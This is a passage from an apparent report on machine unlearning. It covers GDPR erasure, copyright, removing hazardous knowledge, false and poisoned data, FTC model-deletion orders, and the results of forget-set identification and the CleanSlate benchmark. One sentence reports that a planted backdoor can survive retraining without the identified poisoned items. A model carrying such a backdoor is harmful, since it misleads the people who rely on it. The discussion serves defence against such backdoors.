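*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people a right in Article 17 to the erasure of "personal data concerning him or her". Whether this right covers a fact depends on whom the fact concerns, not on its logical relation to the deleted document. Ada's place of work ($c$) concerns her, and so does the supporting fact that she and Ben have the same employer ($r_4$). Ben's job ($r_3$) concerns only Ben. A request from Ada is therefore a reason to remove $r_4$ rather than $r_3$, even though logic gives no reason to prefer either.

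Under EU law, personal data can also include someone else's opinions and assessments of a person, provided that they are linked to that person by their content, purpose or effect. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered this question in *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017). Nowak, a trainee accountant, had asked an examining institute for all the personal data it held on him, and it withheld his examination script. The court ruled that his answers and the examiner's comments on them were personal data. According to a summary of the case, *Peter Nowak*, both may also be subject to rectification or erasure.

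The court decided the case under the GDPR's predecessor, which defined personal data in the same words. But in an earlier case about applications for residence in the Netherlands, the CJEU held that the legal analysis in an internal document was not personal data, as Mondaq's *Court of Justice rules on the definition of personal data* reports. An official's conclusions about an applicant can therefore be personal data even if the legal reasoning behind them is not.

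How this applies to a trained model is less certain. Bogen and colleagues note that researchers often assume Article 17 covers models as well as training data, but call the question "very much up for debate". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, gave a partial answer in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It considers that a model's parameters can "absorb" personal data and that a model trained on such data is not always anonymous. To accept that a model is anonymous, a regulator should at least have evidence that nobody can extract personal training data from it by reasonable means, and that its outputs do not relate to the people in those data.

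The opinion counts information that is wrong because the model inferred it statistically. It therefore covers consequences of the forgotten data as well as restatements of it, and a developer could not defend the answer "Ghent" by pointing out that no document states it. The test also limits the reasoner to means that the developer or someone else is "reasonably likely" to use, so an extraction that would take a decade of computing presumably would not count.

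Privacy requests mostly don't cover generalisations. The EDPB notes that models trained on personal data are often meant to make inferences about people whose data was not used in training. If a developer retrains a medical model without one patient's records, the patient becomes one of those people, and the model may keep the general patterns. But a user who enters the patient's address and gets an estimate of their health is processing personal data, and the GDPR can apply to that use even if the model itself is anonymous.

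Even data that are clearly about Ada may not have to be deleted. *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists exceptions including freedom of expression, legal obligations, public health, scientific research and legal claims. One of these might cover the staff directory, or its publisher might have a separate lawful reason to keep it.

These rules may change. In *Digital rulebook* (2026), a press release of 21 October, the Council of the EU announced the member states' position on reforming data protection and related law. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the Council wants to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and that the EU institutions have yet to negotiate with each other. The courts are also still interpreting that definition. Chiara (2025) discusses a judgment in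 which the CJEU confirmed a "relative approach", under which the same data can be personal for someone who can identify the people in them but not for someone who can't.

### Copyright and "derivative works"

Copyright covers much less of what a model learns from a text. US law, for example, protects an author's expression but leaves facts, ideas and methods free to use. To decide whether an output infringes, a court asks whether it copies the work and whether the two are substantially similar in their protected parts. If a newspaper owned document $d$, it could object to a model that reproduced the article, but not to one that stated Ada's employer in different words. For the same reason, the model could keep the consequence $c$ and the supporting facts.

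Fiction is different because its writers invent its "facts". In *Castle Rock Entertainment v. Carol Publishing Group* (1998), a US appeals court considered a quiz book with 643 questions about the television comedy *Seinfeld*. The publisher argued that the questions only tested facts about the show, but the court replied that the show's writers had made those facts up, so the book had copied their expression. A model that answers one question about Harry Potter reproduces far less than a whole quiz book, but the case suggests that the question sets used to test unlearning on novels probe something closer to protected content than question sets about real people do.

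Copyright divides generalisations in a similar way. It can protect a distinctive character in its own right, which is why Spiderman is such a hard case for a developer, but it does not protect a manner of writing. Jia and colleagues expect a model that has forgotten a novel to get worse at related fan fiction. That is reasonable for the characters and plot, but copyright does not require the model to lose the author's style or its grasp of the genre.

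In copyright law, a "derivative work" is a new work based on an existing one, such as a translation, an abridgement or a film adaptation, and the copyright owner has the right to authorise such works. The term differs from "derivative knowledge". A French translation of a novel is a derivative work, and this report also classes it as a restatement. Stating Ada's place of work, which is derivative knowledge, creates no derivative work. A model never trained on a novel could still write a film script that is a derivative work of it, if the model had learned the plot scene by scene from detailed reviews.

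Some copyright complaints concern copying a text for training, not the model's outputs. Data-level unlearning is the closer match for these complaints, and it would not matter whether the retrained model could still answer questions about the text. Bogen and colleagues make the same distinction for privacy, where a request to delete training data may have nothing to do with what the model outputs.

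### Hazardous abilities and harmless facts

When data is deleted for safety, it doesn't matter where the model learned something. If a model can explain how to make a toxin from retained textbooks alone, the developer has failed, even if a model retrained without the forget set would explain it just as well. Matching the retrained model is therefore the wrong goal. The developer has to remove restatements of the forgotten data, hazardous conclusions that follow from it, and the practical skill of applying that knowledge.

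Supporting facts are the hardest to decide on, because most of them are harmless and useful. Suppose a dangerous procedure depends on ten facts, and nine are in any university textbook. Removing those nine would make the model less useful to students, and an attacker could still look them up. Removing the tenth would block the procedure with little loss to other users, provided that the model cannot work it out from the other nine. So the facts most worth removing are those that are hard to find elsewhere and have few other uses.

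A safety request also tends to name a whole subject instead of particular documents. *From Domains to Instances* (2026) distinguishes requests to forget specific items, such as clinical records, from requests to forget a domain like biosecurity, whose contents nobody can list. It defines the ideal forget set as the real training samples plus everything that conveys the same information. That definition includes restatements but not consequences or supporting facts, so a model that forgot the entire set for a hazardous subject could still infer the hazardous information.

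No choice of facts to delete would make a model safe for every purpose. Bogen and colleagues compare generative AI to the personal computer, which one person can use to commit fraud and another to write a musical. They argue that a technical method cannot predict what people will do with a model's outputs.

### False and poisoned data

Now suppose that $d$ is false, and Ada has never worked for Brill. The model should drop every restatement of the claim. It should usually drop the consequences too, because "Ada works in Ghent" was inferred from a false claim. If the directory independently places her in Ghent, the model can keep that conclusion, just as Doyle's program keeps a belief that has a second justification.

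Correction and privacy require different treatment of the supporting facts. Together, $r_3$ (Ben works for Brill) and $r_4$ (Ada and Ben have the same employer) imply that Ada works for Brill. If she doesn't, at least one of them must be false. When Ada asks for privacy, both can be true, and the developer only has to decide which to hide. To correct the record, the developer has to find out which is false, because deleting only the true one would leave the false one in the model. Correcting a record can therefore uncover mistakes in documents that nobody had questioned.

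A request to delete poisoned data should also cover what the model has generalised from them. Experiments by Bhattacharjee and colleagues showed that a backdoor can survive retraining without the planted items that the defender has identified, so the request should cover the behaviour and treat those items as examples of it.

### Orders to delete the whole model

Regulators sometimes avoid the question of what a model derived from particular data by ordering the developer to delete the model. In a 2021 settlement, the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo storage company Everalbum to delete the face recognition models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos and videos. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete algorithms built with data that a weight-loss app had collected from children without their parents' permission. Both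 orders covered models developed even partly with the data.

The EDPB describes a similar power under the GDPR. If a developer processed personal data unlawfully, a regulator may fine the developer or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, the regulator may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, if that is proportionate. It can consider the gravity of the violation, the risk to the people concerned, the amount of data and the cost of alternatives such as retraining.

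An order of this kind treats everything in the model as derived from the data. This is nearly accurate for a face recognition model trained mostly on the photos in question, since a model retrained without them would recognise very little. But it is far from accurate for a language model when the unlawful records are a tiny fraction of its training text. Bogen and colleagues call erasing a trained model in response to one person's request an "extreme, over-broad interpretation" of Article 17.

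Deleting the model takes away whatever the company gained from the data, and nobody has to measure how much that was. A regulator can also check more easily that a company has stopped using a model than that the model has unlearned something. But deletion doesn't recall answers the model has already given, or undo their effect on other models trained on them.

### From a request to a list of data

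Short of deleting the whole model, somebody has to turn the request into a forget set. An artist who wants a model to forget their work can supply examples, but usually cannot see the training data. D'Angelo, Gullo and Stilo (2025), in *The forget-set identification problem*, treat this as an optimisation problem. The person making the request supplies a set of unwanted examples, $D_u$, and the developer supplies a set of wanted ones, $D_w$. If $M_D$ is the original model and $M_{D\setminus F}$ is a model retrained without $F$, the task is to find

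$$F^* = \arg\max_{F \subseteq D} \; \sigma\left(M_D, M_{D\setminus F}, D_w\right)$$

subject to

$$\left|M_{D\setminus F}(u) - M_D(u)\right| \ge T \quad \text{for every } u \in D_u.$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how similar the two models' predictions are on the wanted examples, and $T$ is the smallest change that counts as forgetting. For an image classifier, the condition requires every unwanted image to end up in a different class.

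D'Angelo and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to solve every case exactly. Trying out forget sets by retraining would take far too long, so their algorithm estimates how much each training image contributes to each prediction. It then chooses images whose total influence is as small as possible on the wanted predictions but reaches a fixed minimum on every unwanted one. They tested each chosen set by retraining the classifier from scratch without it. The table shows average results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes.

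| Unwanted and wanted images | Unwanted predictions changed | Wanted predictions kept | Images removed | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One class against the other nine | 99.9% | 96.5% | 19,266 | 7.7 |
| One class against all ten | 69.5% | 91.0% | 10,297 | 3.3 |
| Several classes against several others | 79.3% | 94.4% | 30,728 | 26.2 |

In the first test, removing the 36,815 training images that looked most like the unwanted ones worked much worse. It changed only 55.4% of the unwanted predictions and kept 65.7% of the wanted ones.

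The forget sets are surprisingly large. A class in CIFAR-10 has only 6,000 images, so more than 13,000 of the 19,266 images removed in the first test belonged to classes that nobody wanted to forget. The study doesn't include the obvious comparison of removing only the unwanted class. Accuracy fell by 7.7 points, about what one would expect from losing one class in ten. But on CIFAR-100, where a class has 600 images, the algorithm removed about 17,000 images and accuracy fell by 15.2 points, far more than losing one class in a hundred can explain.

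The definition encourages such large sets because it counts an example as forgotten only if the prediction changes. When other people's images support the same prediction, they must be deleted too. This suits a safety request, for which the source of the knowledge is irrelevant, but it is a poor fit for privacy, because honouring one person's request could mean deleting data from many people who had not asked for deletion.

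### Songs, books and search results

CleanSlate, the benchmark by Jha, Allouah and colleagues, tests the same step in language models, using a typical copyright request. The model should stop reciting a song or book but still be able to say what it is about. The benchmark contains 4,616 songs from the US charts between 1970 and 2025, 50 books, and 12,088 questions about their content. Each request names 50 works that the model can partly recite, except for one model, for which only 38 works qualified. The benchmark divides each work into overlapping passages of 200 characters and gives the model the first 100 characters of each. A passage counts as extractable if the model has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of generating the exact remaining text.

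A list of official copies would miss most of the relevant text. The lyrics of *Never Gonna Give You Up* appear in a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. In one training collection, matching sequences of five or more words covered 94% of the lyrics and came from at least 147 documents. Some of the relevant text can also be older than the work. About a fifth of the words in *Red Terror*, a recent song by The Weeknd, appeared in matching sequences in a collection that predates the song, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

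Jha and colleagues compared forget sets built by searching the training data against a set built from the exact passages used in the test. They ran three unlearning methods on each set: SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL. UNDIAL trains a model to match its original predictions, but with the forgotten words made less likely. The table uses one of the search methods and shows averages over three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

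| Forget set | Unlearning method | Requested passages suppressed | Other passages suppressed | Change in general abilities (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search results | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| Search results | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Search results | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Exact passages | SimNPO | 100.0% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| Exact passages | UNDIAL | 100.0% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
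| Exact passages | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

UNDIAL suppressed nearly all the requested passages when search results were used as the forget set, so the forget set alone doesn't explain SimNPO's weaker suppression with the same results. No combination of method and forget set was selective, because wherever the requested passages largely disappeared, most of the extractable passages from other works did too.

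Unlearning often removed the works' wording more than knowledge of their content, an outcome copyright would allow. With the exact passages, UNDIAL lowered accuracy on the content questions by an average of 2.6 points. SimNPO lowered it by 9.6, mostly because one model, Qwen3-8B, fell 21.9 points from its original 34.7.

The comparison between forget sets is uneven because they differ in size. For the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, this search method produced 2,737 training passages and the exact text produced 67,323. Training made the same number of passes over each set, so the larger sets also led to more updates to the model.

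Jha and colleagues suggest that unlearning damaged the model's knowledge of other works because songs share so much of their language. A simpler explanation is that the retain set consisted of 1,646 Wikipedia passages, so the training did nothing to preserve other lyrics. Peleg and colleagues stress that a retain set has to mark a clear boundary around the topic to be forgotten. Repeating the experiment with a retain set of other songs would show how much of the damage comes from the shared language and how much from the missing boundary.
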